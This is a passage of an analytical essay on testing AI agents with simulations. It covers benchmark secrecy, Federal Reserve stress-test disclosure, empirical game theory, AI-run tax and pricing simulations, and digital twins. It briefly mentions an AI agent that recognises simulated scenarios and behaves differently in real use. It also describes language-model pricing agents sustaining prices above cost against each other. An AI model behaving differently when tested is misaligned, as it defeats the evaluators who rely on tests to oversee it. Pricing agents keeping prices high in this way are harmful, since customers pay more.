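Makers of AI benchmarks often publish some tasks and keep others private. This protects the private tasks from ending up in training data by accident. But many models run only on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the private tasks there, and the developer could record them. An agreement not to keep them helps only if the developer honours it.

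Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to criticise. OpenAI and an independent group both found faults in SWE-bench Pro by reading its public tasks. If all the tasks had been private, a correct solution rejected by a faulty test would have looked like a failure of the model. Kupiec's *A regulatory stress test to-do list* makes the same complaint about bank regulators, who keep their models confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate the models are.

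An organiser who rotates tasks can recover some of this scrutiny by publishing each set after retiring it. Outsiders then find faults in time to improve the next set, though too late to correct the old scores. The organiser can also let a few outside auditors read the current tasks in confidence. Both options cost money because someone has to keep writing new tasks of equal difficulty. Chatbot Arena avoids that cost because its users supply new questions for free.

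### Should banks see the model that tests them?

Bank regulators have argued about test secrecy for a decade. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how far each large bank's capital would fall in an imagined recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and the capital ratio divides it by the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Since 2020 the result has helped to set a requirement for each bank:

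stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends

A bank whose capital ratio starts at 12%, falls to 8.5% in the test and that plans dividends worth 0.5% of its weighted assets needs a buffer of 4%. If those assets are $500 billion, the buffer is $20 billion. If the bank reduced its projected loss by one percentage point without becoming safer, it would free $5 billion of capital. The buffer can't go below 2.5%, so a bank at that minimum would gain nothing.

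For years the Fed published a new scenario before each stress test, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other variables, but gave only limited information about the models it used to estimate banks' losses in that scenario. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that if banks knew the models in full, they would take risks in areas the models covered badly.

Leitner and Williams worked out when such secrecy does more good than harm. In their theoretical model, a bank knows how risky an asset is, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate and wants the bank to take less risk than the bank wants to. If the regulator reveals the estimate, the bank buys any asset that will pass, including assets it knows to be dangerous. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank may avoid a good asset for fear of failing.

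Suppose a bank earns $10 million on a set of loans if it passes the test. A cautious bank would lose $30 million by failing and makes the loans only if the chance of passing is at least 75%. A reckless bank would lose $5 million and needs a chance of only 33%. The regulator's model passes loans with these probabilities:

| | Sound loans | Dangerous loans |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 70% | 25% |
| Easier test | 80% | 40% |

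If the test is hard and secret, the cautious bank makes neither sound loans nor dangerous ones. Making the test easier persuades the cautious bank to make the sound loans, but the reckless bank then makes the dangerous ones as well. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the right passing mark for each bank. Full disclosure is better if the banks are very different and the regulator must apply one mark to all of them.

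Disclosing part of the model can be better still. The regulator might tell a bank only whether an asset's estimated value is above some cutoff. A bank told that the asset is below the cutoff will usually avoid it, so the regulator can deter risky investment without making the test so hard that sound assets often fail. In the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) say some disclosure may be optimal when banks are keen on risk or when a capital shortfall costs them little. These results depend on the regulator keeping to its announced policy, and they don't measure how much real banks would game the test.

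In the same way, a secret simulation could discourage companies from building good AI agents. A company may know that its shopping agent negotiates well, but leave negotiation out because an unknown simulated seller might misread an offer and make the agent fail.

### The Federal Reserve opens its models

In December 2024 the Fed said it would open the test to public comment, and several business groups sued over the test's secrecy. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full, including the equations and coefficients, and to seek comment each year on the scenarios and any important change to the models. The banks objected to the test partly on grounds of fairness. Vice Chair Michelle Bowman argued that capital requirements should not escape public scrutiny and that firms deserve clear rules (Federal Reserve, 2025). She also criticised the test's "unreasonable year-over-year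 volatility" and its lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

In *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Fed staff members Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) expected disclosure to help banks plan and let outside experts improve the models. They also warned that it could delay important updates while risks built up in areas the models treat leniently.

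Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would game the published models by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate and by buying temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He also expected the comment process to weaken the test. Suppose a model overestimates losses on one kind of loan by $2 billion and underestimates them on another by $2 billion. Banks will complain about the first error but not the second, so correcting only what they complain about leaves the estimate of total losses $2 billion too low.

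He worried most that if all the banks studied the same model, they might neglect their own ways of measuring risk and buy the same assets. Losses on those assets would then hit every bank at once, much as they hit the trading funds of August 2007. Partial disclosure carries this risk too. In 2019 the Fed began showing how its models treated sample loan portfolios. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by Leitner and Williams, explains that too many banks might copy the samples because they know how the Fed will score them. AI companies that train their agents in the same published simulator could likewise end up with agents that fail together.

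The dispute was also about how strict the new models were. Barr calculated that the revised models for loans, trading and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in 2024 or 2025, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last, because that model relies on estimates from the banking industry.

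In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' capital buffers until 2027 so it could calculate the next ones with models the public had commented on. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again and called the frozen buffers outdated. All 32 banks in the June 2026 test stayed above the minimum, but the result did not change their capital requirements.

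The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). They largely follow the proposals. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to make requirements about 50% less volatile without materially changing their total.

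Averaging alone would have about that effect if results in different years were independent. Let *x*ₜ be a bank's result in year *t*. Without averaging, the requirement changes by *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ from one year to the next. With averaging, it changes by (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂)/2, which is half as large on average. The drawback is that if a bank suddenly takes more risk, its requirement rises by only half as much in the first year.

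One of the final rules makes gaming the test harder. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. Buying protection against one shock therefore helps a bank little if the other does more damage.

It is too early to know how much banks will game the published models, since the Fed will first use them in the 2027 test. Researchers could look for gaming by checking whether large banks shift toward the assets that the models treat most leniently more than banks too small for the test do. Barr preferred to reduce the incentive for gaming by separating the test results from binding capital requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Banks would then gain less by gaming the test, but a bad result would also put less pressure on them to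 become safer.

### A hidden draw from the wrong range

Secrecy, randomisation and rotation all affect what developers know about the test. They don't make its scenarios more like real use. Let *w* be the share of real situations that fall within the range of scenarios the tester draws from. Then

real failure rate = *w* × (rate inside the range) + (1 − *w*) × (rate outside it)

Suppose hidden test scenarios are drawn from a range that covers 95% of real situations. If an agent fails in 0.5% of situations inside that range and 30% of those outside it, its real failure rate is about 2%, four times what the test shows. Drawing ten times as many scenarios from the same range would measure the 0.5% more precisely but would not narrow this gap. On-road emission tests have the same problem because they cover only set ranges of temperature and altitude. The problem also arises when an agent recognises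 every simulated scenario as a simulation and behaves differently in real situations.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed bases its recession scenario on American recessions since the Second World War, in which inflation and interest rates typically fell. Existing bonds gain value when rates fall, and the Federal Reserve (2026) lists smaller gains on banks' securities among the reasons for that year's results. A bank with too many long-term bonds could therefore look stronger in the test and still be in danger if rates rose, and keeping the models secret would not reveal that danger.

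Testers can let outsiders look for such gaps by publishing the range of possible scenarios and keeping secret only which ones each test will use. For a simulated market, they might publish how many agents can share a model, how long an outage can last and what kinds of fraud can occur. A payments company could then point out that real outages last for hours while the simulated ones never exceed a minute, without learning which outage the next test will contain. Developers would tune their agents to the published range, but if it covers most real situations, much of that tuning would help customers too.

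## Can a simulation include the learning of its agents and users?

Even if a test is secret, random and regularly replaced, its simulated sellers can still behave as they did before the rules changed. A developer can instead simulate how participants revise their behaviour, to try to find *b*₁, the behaviour they would settle into under the new rules. The developer then has to specify what each participant wants and how it learns, and may get either wrong.

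### Searching for a stable set of strategies

Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses a simulator to find strategies that participants would have no reason to abandon. A strategy here is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by switching alone. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work on the method. In its fullest form, it runs as follows:

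1. Choose a few strategies.
2. Simulate the combinations of these strategies many times and record each participant's average payoff in a table.
3. Find an equilibrium of the table.
4. Search for the best response, the strategy that earns most against rivals who play that equilibrium.
5. If the best response gains more than a chosen amount, add it to the table and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

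A popular version, policy-space response oracles, uses reinforcement learning to train the new strategy in step 4, so it can find strategies the developer didn't think of.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the payoff table with an auction in which three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays their bid. Under each strategy, a bidder bids a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to them. The table shows one bidder's average payoff over 10,000 simulations when both rivals use the same fraction.

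| Own bid | Both rivals bid 0.7 | Both rivals bid 0.5 | Both rivals bid 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22.0 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| 0.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.0 | 36.9 | 51.5 |

Suppose the analysis starts with 0.7 as the only strategy, so everyone earns 22.0. The best response is 0.5, which earns 29.9, so the developer adds it. In the enlarged game, everyone bids 0.5 and earns 36.8. The best response is now 0.3, which earns 36.9. Once the developer adds 0.3, everyone bids it and earns 51.5, and neither of the other fractions does better against it.

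In the second round, switching from 0.5 to 0.3 gains only 0.1, so a developer whose stopping rule ignored gains below 0.5 would have stopped there and forecast a payoff of 36.8. Each bidder's payoff is 40% higher in the next equilibrium, so a small remaining gain doesn't show that the forecast is close to the final outcome. Chance can also hide or create a gain this small. In another auction experiment, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria with 100 simulations per combination, and these gradually disappeared as the number of simulations rose to 1,000.

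The result also depends on the number of bidders. When five bidders all bid 0.3, each earns 37.6, but one who switched to 0.5 would earn 39.2, so bidding 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium. As in the forecast of Boston's school choices, a wrong assumption about who takes part can make predictions inaccurate even when the model of participants' behavior is good.

Adding strategies doesn't always bring the analysis closer to an equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues describe a game with four strategies in which the gain from the best deviation is 3 when the table contains only the first strategy, 4 with the first two, 5 with the first three, and zero only when the fourth is included. A best-response search would have found the fourth strategy immediately, so the risk is greatest when developers add strategies in an arbitrary order. But always responding to the current equilibrium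 can also produce strategies that do well only against it, so some versions of the search train each new strategy against a mixture that includes every earlier one.

The table grows quickly. Twenty interchangeable sellers with five strategies can form 10,626 combinations. One simulated supply chain took seven hours of processor time per run, and at that speed a single processor would need about eight and a half years to run each combination once. But to test whether all 20 sellers would stay with one candidate strategy, a developer needs only that combination and the four in which a single seller switches.

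Researchers have used the method to forecast the effect of a rule change. In the first tournament based on that supply chain, competing programs that ran computer companies bought far too many parts. In 2006, Vorobeychik and colleagues studied whether higher storage costs would stop this. They built a payoff table for each storage cost and found its equilibrium. Higher costs reduced the purchases, but no reasonable cost solved the problem. A simulation with fixed buyers could not have answered this question, because their purchases would have stayed the same whatever the storage cost.

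### Taxes and taxpayers that learn together

A simulation can also include a rule-maker that learns. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates an economy in which four or ten agents gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner sets income tax rates. Both use reinforcement learning, the agents to maximise their own utility and the planner to maximise a measure of social welfare. Training is unstable if the agents and planner start learning at the same time, because each tax change alters what the agents should do. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

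In a simple economy with one decision per agent, the planner found nearly the same taxes as Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the larger economy with four agents, the planner's taxes raised average welfare (weighted towards poorer agents) by 8% compared with Saez's formula, and the product of equality and productivity by 12%, even though the agents learned to avoid tax.

Zheng and colleagues claim that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt to each policy. This is true of the simulated economy. A forecast for a real one also needs the right invariant parameters, and here the researchers assumed them. An agent's utility is

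utility = (*C*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − *L*

where *C* is money, *L* is labour and η controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Take a worker who makes one decision, has no other income and receives no share of the tax revenue. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 40%, this formula implies that the worker cuts labour by 25% when η is 0.5 and by 58% when η is 0.25. More training would help the agent find the right response for its η, but it can't reveal which η describes real workers.

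*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax policies depends on the chosen welfare measure and on the assumption that people can respond only through the modelled actions. A real taxpayer might also move abroad. Zheng and colleagues themselves say their conclusions are not meant for any real economy.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained agents with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model played both the planner and 100 workers with invented biographies and incomes based on US census data. Workers chose their weekly hours, and the planner could change each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points per simulated year. The model's weights stayed fixed, so both sides learned from their prompts, which listed earlier choices and results. For example, a worker's prompt might include a note that working less had lowered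 its utility, so it should work more.

The planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. According to the paper's abstract, the planner improves on Saez's taxes, but the results show the reverse. The researchers tuned a schedule by trying changes to the planner's solution and labelled it as Saez's, and this schedule raised welfare by 114%. Some of the 93% gain may also come from a penalty the researchers chose. Workers lost a fixed amount of utility when the language model judged them dissatisfied with their taxes, so the planner could raise welfare by pleasing them.

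The planner seemed to do better when workers had more time to adapt. It reached 62% of the best welfare with tax years of 8 steps and 90% with tax years of 128 steps, which were long enough for workers to stop adjusting. However, the runs with short tax years were also much shorter overall, so the planner had less time to learn too.

Karten and colleagues also claim to mitigate the Lucas critique by letting workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. Voting makes the rules change with the economy, but the critique concerns how people respond to such changes, which the simulation addresses better by letting workers readjust their hours. The main experiments never compare the simulated response to a tax change with that of real workers. Skills are fixed, so nobody can train for a better job, and workers can change their hours instantly. The claim therefore holds only to the extent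 that the prompts reproduce how people learn.

### What an agent with fixed weights can learn

In Kim and colleagues' simulated AI marketplace, only the users learned, but the framework behind it also lets the companies' systems adapt. For example, a chatbot that receives poor search results can switch to another search service. The original service then loses traffic and has a reason to specialise.

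The results show why learning by one side may not be enough. Qwen3 lost much of its market share by entering late, but DeepSeek V3.2 apparently lost none. DeepSeek received 12.0% of the questions after entering late and 11.6% over the same period in the market where it was present from the start, though with so few users this could be chance. A real company in either position could have cut its price or improved its product, and the simulation can't show how much difference that would have made.

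Han and colleagues distinguish agents that reason and remember from agents that acquire lasting skills. The first kind can change its beliefs about a market, but its underlying abilities stay the same throughout the simulation. The second kind might write a bidding routine, save it and use it in every later market. They found that the second kind is rare in a review of 737 simulation papers, which language models classified while people checked the doubtful cases. They also warn that a more advanced simulation can still produce inconsistent answers about a changed policy.

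A language model with fixed weights can learn only from what is in its prompt, memory and tools. A selling agent that sees only the last four weeks of prices can't notice that a rival holds a sale every tenth week. A habit from training, such as accepting the first offer, may continue even when it loses money, unless the agent's notes record the losses and the model acts on them. Saved notes and programs let the agent learn more, if the model can use them. A company can also retrain or replace the model.

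Such agents may also learn too fast. The simulated workers stopped adjusting to a new tax within 120 steps, whereas real people may need years to change jobs. Measured changes in how people use AI systems have taken from a few minutes to many months. A developer should therefore compare both the speed and the final result of simulated learning with records of real learning.

### Pricing algorithms as a test

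Pricing is a good area for comparing simulations of learning agents with reality, because businesses already use pricing software and outsiders can record the prices. The main concern is that the software will learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to.

Suppose two shops sell the same product and would earn $100 a week between them at a high price. Sharing the customers gives each shop $50. Undercutting slightly gives one shop nearly $100 this week, but if the other then cuts its price to cost, both earn nothing afterwards. If a shop values a dollar next week at δ dollars today, keeping the price high is worth

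50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

This exceeds $100 whenever δ is above 0.5. A patient shop that expects retaliation should therefore keep its price high.

Many simulations use Q-learning, in which a program estimates the present and future profit from each price and updates the estimate after every sale. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites Calvano and colleagues among the evidence that pricing algorithms can sustain high prices without communicating. It also notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports two further objections: the programs often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. Later research found that the high prices depended on how much the programs experiment, their settings and the structure of the market.

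Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested how much the learning rule affects prices. They paired each of seven standard algorithms with itself and with every other, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. After 10 million periods, prices were near cost in 25 of the 28 markets. The clearest exception was the market with two sellers using UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has tried less often. Their price stayed 93% of the way from cost to the maximum allowed. A developer who had tested only UCB would therefore have forecast very high prices, even though most of the other algorithms led to prices near cost.

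Learning time is a problem for either forecast. When neither algorithm used its rival's prices, markets needed a median of 600,000 periods to settle near cost, which is 68 years if shops change their prices once an hour. Pairs of algorithms that could use the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods, or about 14 months at the same rate. The final price may therefore matter less to customers than the prices they pay while the algorithms are still learning.

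Sellers run by language models avoid the long training but add a new source of uncertainty. Bichler and colleagues gave some of these sellers the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and asked for one new price each period. Two such sellers could keep prices well above cost. Other sellers received a summary of past results and chose probabilities for different prices, which then applied for 25 periods. When two of these competed, prices moved towards cost. The difference came from how the researchers connected the model to the market, so knowing the model and its prompt isn't enough to forecast the price.

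Mixed markets behaved differently again. In some, one seller set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win customers, then raised it. Both could profit this way, but the price kept moving. Testing each type of seller against a copy of itself would not have revealed this pattern.

Field data can test the direction of these forecasts more easily than the mechanism behind them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites economic studies of real pricing algorithms at German petrol stations and among Amazon sellers. Suppose petrol stations' profit margins rise after they adopt pricing software. The software may have learned to avoid price wars, as in the simulations, or it may have learned when drivers will pay more. Stations without nearby rivals can help separate these explanations, because they have no price war to avoid. If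 margins rise only where competing stations both use the software, reduced competition becomes the more likely explanation.

Even that result would not confirm the simulated learning process. A station that changed its price ten times a day would need 164 years to go through 600,000 periods. If its margins rose within a year or two, it probably used a faster method, software trained beforehand, or human-written rules. Higher margins at petrol stations would support the general warning about pricing software, but would not show that a Q-learning simulation can predict how high prices will go or how soon.

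### Many outcomes and missing strategies

A simulation that includes learning can still have several stable outcomes. In the two-shop example, sufficiently patient sellers could sustain any price between cost and the most profitable one, because the threat of a price war would deter undercutting at any of these prices. Game theory shows that these outcomes are possible, but the market's history and the sellers' learning rules determine which one occurs. A developer can run the simulation from many starting points and report every outcome. If 70% of the runs end with low prices, that figure depends on the starting points the developer chose, so the real market doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of low prices.

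Learning may also never settle. Suppose fast replies win customers from low prices, low prices win them from detailed offers, and detailed offers win them from fast replies. If every seller switches to whatever would have beaten last month's favourite, the market will cycle through the three strategies indefinitely. There is an equilibrium in which sellers use each strategy a third of the time, but a forecast based on it could be wrong every month. Similarly, in Karten and colleagues' elections with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every tax year, and welfare rose and fell with it. In such cases, a developer can report the range of prices or welfare and the length of each phase instead of a single final value.

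A developer should also vary the learning rule. If prices stay near cost with slow learners, fast learners and language models that see different information, the forecast doesn't depend on which of them companies will use. If the results differ as much as in Bichler and colleagues' tests, the developer has to find out what pricing software the sellers are likely to adopt. Profit gives some guidance, because businesses have a reason to buy software that earns more. Language-model sellers earned more than most standard algorithms by adapting faster, but this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that made full use of the rival's prices.

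Simulated agents can learn only actions that the simulator allows, whatever learning rule they use. If sellers can change only their prices, they will never learn to write fake reviews, however long they train. An equilibrium means only that nobody gains by switching to another strategy the search has considered. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that little theory connects such results to the full game, so confidence in the results rests mainly on experiments.

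Letting outsiders enter their own agents can uncover some of the missing strategies. In the supply-chain tournament, for example, separate research groups wrote competing programs. A platform could run a similar contest before release, pay for strategies that beat the current equilibrium, and let entrants propose tools that the simulator lacks. The contest would still miss strategies that depend on technology nobody has yet, or that entrants prefer to save for the real market.

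## Can live data keep a simulation accurate after deployment?

Data from the open market can reveal strategies that sellers held back from a contest before release. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular deployed system, and its operators keep it up to date with data from that system. A twin of a shopping platform would take in each day's orders and complaints, so its simulated market would start the next day roughly where the real one ended.

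Data assimilation repeatedly corrects a running simulation with new observations, weighting the simulation's predictions and the observations by their uncertainty. In *Agent-based models of the United States wealth distribution with Ensemble Kalman Filter*, Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2025) explain that calibration sets a model's fixed parameters before the forecast, while assimilation keeps adjusting the model during it. Meteorologists did most to develop the method, and it is one reason seven-day weather forecasts became more accurate than five-day forecasts were in the 1990s.

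### One correction

Data assimilation is a cycle. The simulation forecasts the next observation, the operators make that observation, they correct the simulation, and it forecasts again from the corrected state. Suppose a twin forecasts 100 fraud complaints for tomorrow, with a standard deviation of 20. The platform then counts 130, but the count has a standard deviation of 10 because some complaints are duplicates or mistakes. The weight on the difference is

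weight = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance) = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The corrected estimate is 100 + 0.8 × (130 − 100) = 124. Its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 20² = 80, so its standard deviation is about 8.9, lower than that of either the forecast or the count. If the count had been less reliable, with a standard deviation of 40, the weight would have been 0.2 and the estimate 106.

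The twin now runs forward from 124, and its uncertainty grows because simulated customers behave partly at random. If a day of trading adds 320 to the variance, the next forecast has a variance of 80 + 320 = 400. Its standard deviation is therefore 20 again, and the next update uses the same weight. The calculation assumes that the forecast and the count are each as likely to be too high as too low.

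### Filters for simulated agents

The original version of this method, the Kalman filter, uses linear equations to calculate how uncertainty grows. A simulated market is a computer program without such equations, so researchers run many copies of it and measure the uncertainty from the differences between them.

In an ensemble Kalman filter, the operators might run 100 copies of the twin with different random events and correct each one towards the observation. They can also correct quantities that nobody observed. Suppose copies with more complaints also tend to have more dishonest sellers, with a covariance of 150 between the two. The twin had estimated 40 dishonest sellers, and the 30 extra complaints raise that estimate by 150/500 × 30 = 9, to 49. The method adds and subtracts values, so it suits counts and prices but not the text in an agent's memory.

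A particle filter runs many copies of the simulation, called particles. It discards those that fit the observations badly and duplicates those that fit well, without editing any of them. In *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter*, Malleson, Minors and colleagues (2019) suggest that leaving the copies unedited may be an advantage, because changing an agent's internal state from outside could make its behaviour nonsensical.

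The drawback is that simulating more agents requires many more copies. If every agent turns left or right at random between two observations, each additional agent doubles the number of copies needed. About one copy in 1,000 will match the choices of all 10 agents, and about one in a million will match those of 20.

Malleson and colleagues measured this growth in a simulated railway station, where passengers walked from three entrances to two exits and fast walkers passed slow ones on a random side. One run of the simulation stood in for the real station, and the filter regularly received everyone's position with some noise added. With 40 passengers, the filter needed about 10,000 particles to reach an error similar to that with 10 passengers. The researchers expect that hundreds or thousands of passengers would probably require millions of particles. The task was also easy because the filter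 was given each passenger's entry time, maximum walking speed and intended exit in advance.

Running 10,000 copies of a simulation would take a great deal of computing if the agents were language models. The larger market in Magentic Marketplace had 400 agents, so 10,000 copies would contain 4 million. An ensemble filter needs far fewer copies, and Suchak, Kieu and colleagues applied one to crowds in *Coupling an agent-based model and an ensemble Kalman filter* (2024). With language-model agents, operators would still have to turn a correction, such as 50 more distrustful customers, into believable memories for particular agents.

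### Counting pedestrians in Leeds

Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, first tried an ensemble Kalman filter on an artificial problem, estimating how many people were in a building as they came and went. The typical error was 8.5 people before each correction with noisy counts and 3.4 after it. The counts alone had an error of 3.8, so the simulation added some information. But the same model had generated the "real" data, which makes the task easier than estimating occupancy in an actual building.

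They then used hourly counts from a camera on Briggate, a shopping street in Leeds. Their model simulated shoppers and workers travelling into the city and home again, and the filter corrected it every hour. The table compares its forecasts over 30 weekdays with very simple forecasts.

| Forecast of the next hourly count | Typical error (people) |
|---|---|
| Simulation, 10 copies | 1,141 |
| Simulation, 100 copies | 549 |
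| Simulation, 1,000 copies | 457 |
| Average for that hour in earlier data | 565 |
| Count one hour before | 519 |
| Count at the same time the day before | 436 |
| Count at the same time the week before | 330 |

Even with 1,000 copies, the simulation did worse than repeating last week's count. Ward and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the simple forecasts use past data that their model ignored. It is still the relevant comparison for an operator deciding whether to pay for a twin. A simulation could justify its cost by answering questions that last week's count can't, such as what would happen if a shop closed. However, an accurate hourly forecast wouldn't show that those answers were right.

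### Where the agents are and how they decide

A filter can correct a simulation's state, meaning where the agents are now and what they have, or its parameters, which govern how they decide. Correcting only the state can hide a faulty model for as long as data keep arriving. Suppose complaints grow by 20% a week but the simulation assumes 10%. Weekly corrections keep its count close to the true number. If the data stop when there are 100 complaints, the simulation will predict 146 four weeks later, when the true number will be 207.

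*Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck and colleagues, 2026) compared correcting only a simulation's state with correcting its rates as well, using a simulated epidemic among 4,000 agents. The area had 100 districts, each with its own transmission and recovery rates, and the filter started with wrong guesses for all 200 rates. It received noisy counts of infected and resistant people in each district for 30 time steps, after which the data stopped. When the filter had corrected only the state, the forecast then deteriorated rapidly. When it had also corrected the rates, the forecast of the totals was still accurate 70 steps later, although errors within districts had grown.

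This is one of the more encouraging recent results, but the data again came from the same kind of model that the filter was correcting. Real data may also contain too little information about the parameters. In Ward and colleagues' artificial building, the true arrival and departure rates were both more than two standard deviations from the filter's estimates. The filter still estimated their ratio, which determines the average number of people inside, at 200, close to the true value of 203.5.

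Such an error matters when conditions change. A market will hold about 200 customers if 50 enter each hour and a quarter of those present leave, or if 100 enter and half leave. An advertisement that brings in 50 more an hour would raise the number to 400 in the first market and 300 in the second. A brief disturbance would help distinguish the two, because the second market returns to normal twice as fast.

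In Ward and colleagues' first model of Briggate, people could walk the whole street in about four minutes, so the hourly counts depended almost entirely on how many people arrived. The walking and shopping parameters hardly affected the counts, so the counts couldn't be used to estimate them. The researchers say that conclusions about shopping behaviour drawn from the fitted model would have been wrong, even where the model matched the camera counts.

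*Estimation of agent-based models using sequential Monte Carlo methods* uses a particle filter to estimate a model's parameters and track a variable that nobody observes directly. On a shopping platform, such a variable might be customers' trust in their agents.

### Twins of economies

Oswald and colleagues applied an ensemble Kalman filter to two simple models of how wealth is divided among Americans, using monthly estimates for groups such as the richest 1% and the poorest half. The models already matched the period from 1990 to 2022 fairly well, and the filter improved the fit. A filter that keeps moving a model towards the data would normally improve the fit somewhat, so this is weaker evidence than accurate forecasts of later months.

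Larger economic models exist, including one that represents Austria's whole population with 8.8 million agents. Oswald and colleagues report that its short-term forecasts were about as good as those of standard economic methods. They suggest that data assimilation might let such a model forecast further ahead.

Simulations built on language models are further from being digital twins, even when their developers use the term. In *EconSimulacra*, Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) call their system a digital twin platform. In their case study, 30 simulated households shop, travel and post on social media for nine days, during which a restaurant sells pizza at a 40% discount. The researchers checked whether sales rose with the number of posts about pizza but levelled off as the restaurant became crowded, a pattern an earlier study had found in real streets. The pattern appeared with all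 four language models they tried, but disappeared when they removed the agents' "stress levels", which combine hunger, tiredness, crowding and other pressures.

This supports their explanation of how online attention and crowding interact. But the simulation received no live data and did not represent any particular town, so it isn't a digital twin in the sense used here. The survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026) also uses the term broadly, covering language-model simulations of economies and stock markets.

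A digital twin of an online community would also have to predict who takes part. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) notes that language-model simulations usually keep the same agents throughout, whereas real accounts join, leave and return. Ward and colleagues suggest reserving space in the model for the largest possible number of agents and setting the unused places to zero. This method lets a filter handle newcomers, but it doesn't predict when they will arrive or what they will want.

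### A rule nobody has tried

The Lucas critique still applies to a twin whose state and parameters are exactly right, because all its data were collected under the current rules, as in the refund example. Oswald and colleagues similarly accept that no model will be accurate enough in an entirely unforeseen situation, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

Live data shorten the time during which the twin is wrong after a rule changes. Suppose a new rule raises complaints from 100 a day to 200, and the twin expects each day to resemble the last. With a weight of 0.8 on new observations, its estimate reaches 180 after one day and 196 after two. But after a long quiet period, the copies may have become so similar that the weight is only 0.2. The estimate then reaches 120 after one day and 189 after ten.

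Operators can prevent this by keeping the copies different. In a second version of the Leeds model, Ward and colleagues drew new rates of growth and decline for every copy each midnight, then used the day's counts to see which copies fitted best. This makes the twin adapt faster, but its forecasts on ordinary days become less certain.

A twin that learns quickly after a rule change doesn't help the platform decide whether to make the change. To decide, the platform needs data collected under the new rule, which it could get by, for example, trying the rule in one city first. The twin could then use that data to estimate the response to a wider rollout, although sellers who operate everywhere may not bother to adapt to a rule that applies in one place.

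### False alarms and late alarms

An operator also needs to detect unannounced changes in the system, which statisticians call drift. The simplest detector raises an alarm when the twin's forecast error exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. The figures below assume that daily errors are independent and normally distributed, and that a real change shifts them by two standard deviations.

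| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 22 days | 2 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 370 days | 6 days |

Monitoring more quantities causes more false alarms. With 20 independent measures and the higher threshold, one would occur about every 18 days.

Small changes take much longer to detect. With the higher threshold, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the errors takes about 155 days. Averaging the errors over 16-day blocks and setting the threshold at two standard deviations of those averages cuts this to about 32 days, still with roughly one false alarm a year. A fast detector for large changes and a slow one for small changes can run together, and either alarm could trigger the short tests that a platform uses after an agent's update.

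A drift alarm doesn't show why the data changed. Fraud may rise because criminals have a new tool, or because they have learned which orders the platform's own fraud detector doesn't flag. The second kind of drift is an effect of performative prediction. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) developed a test for it in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*.

To test whether a system's decisions change who applies, its operator can replace some decisions with a fixed pattern unrelated to merit. A lender might approve everyone in the lower half of incomes and reject everyone in the upper half, swapping the two groups every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, each group's share of applications will grow while the lender is approving it and stop growing after the swap. A recession could also change who applies, but that change wouldn't reverse each time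 the lender swapped the groups.

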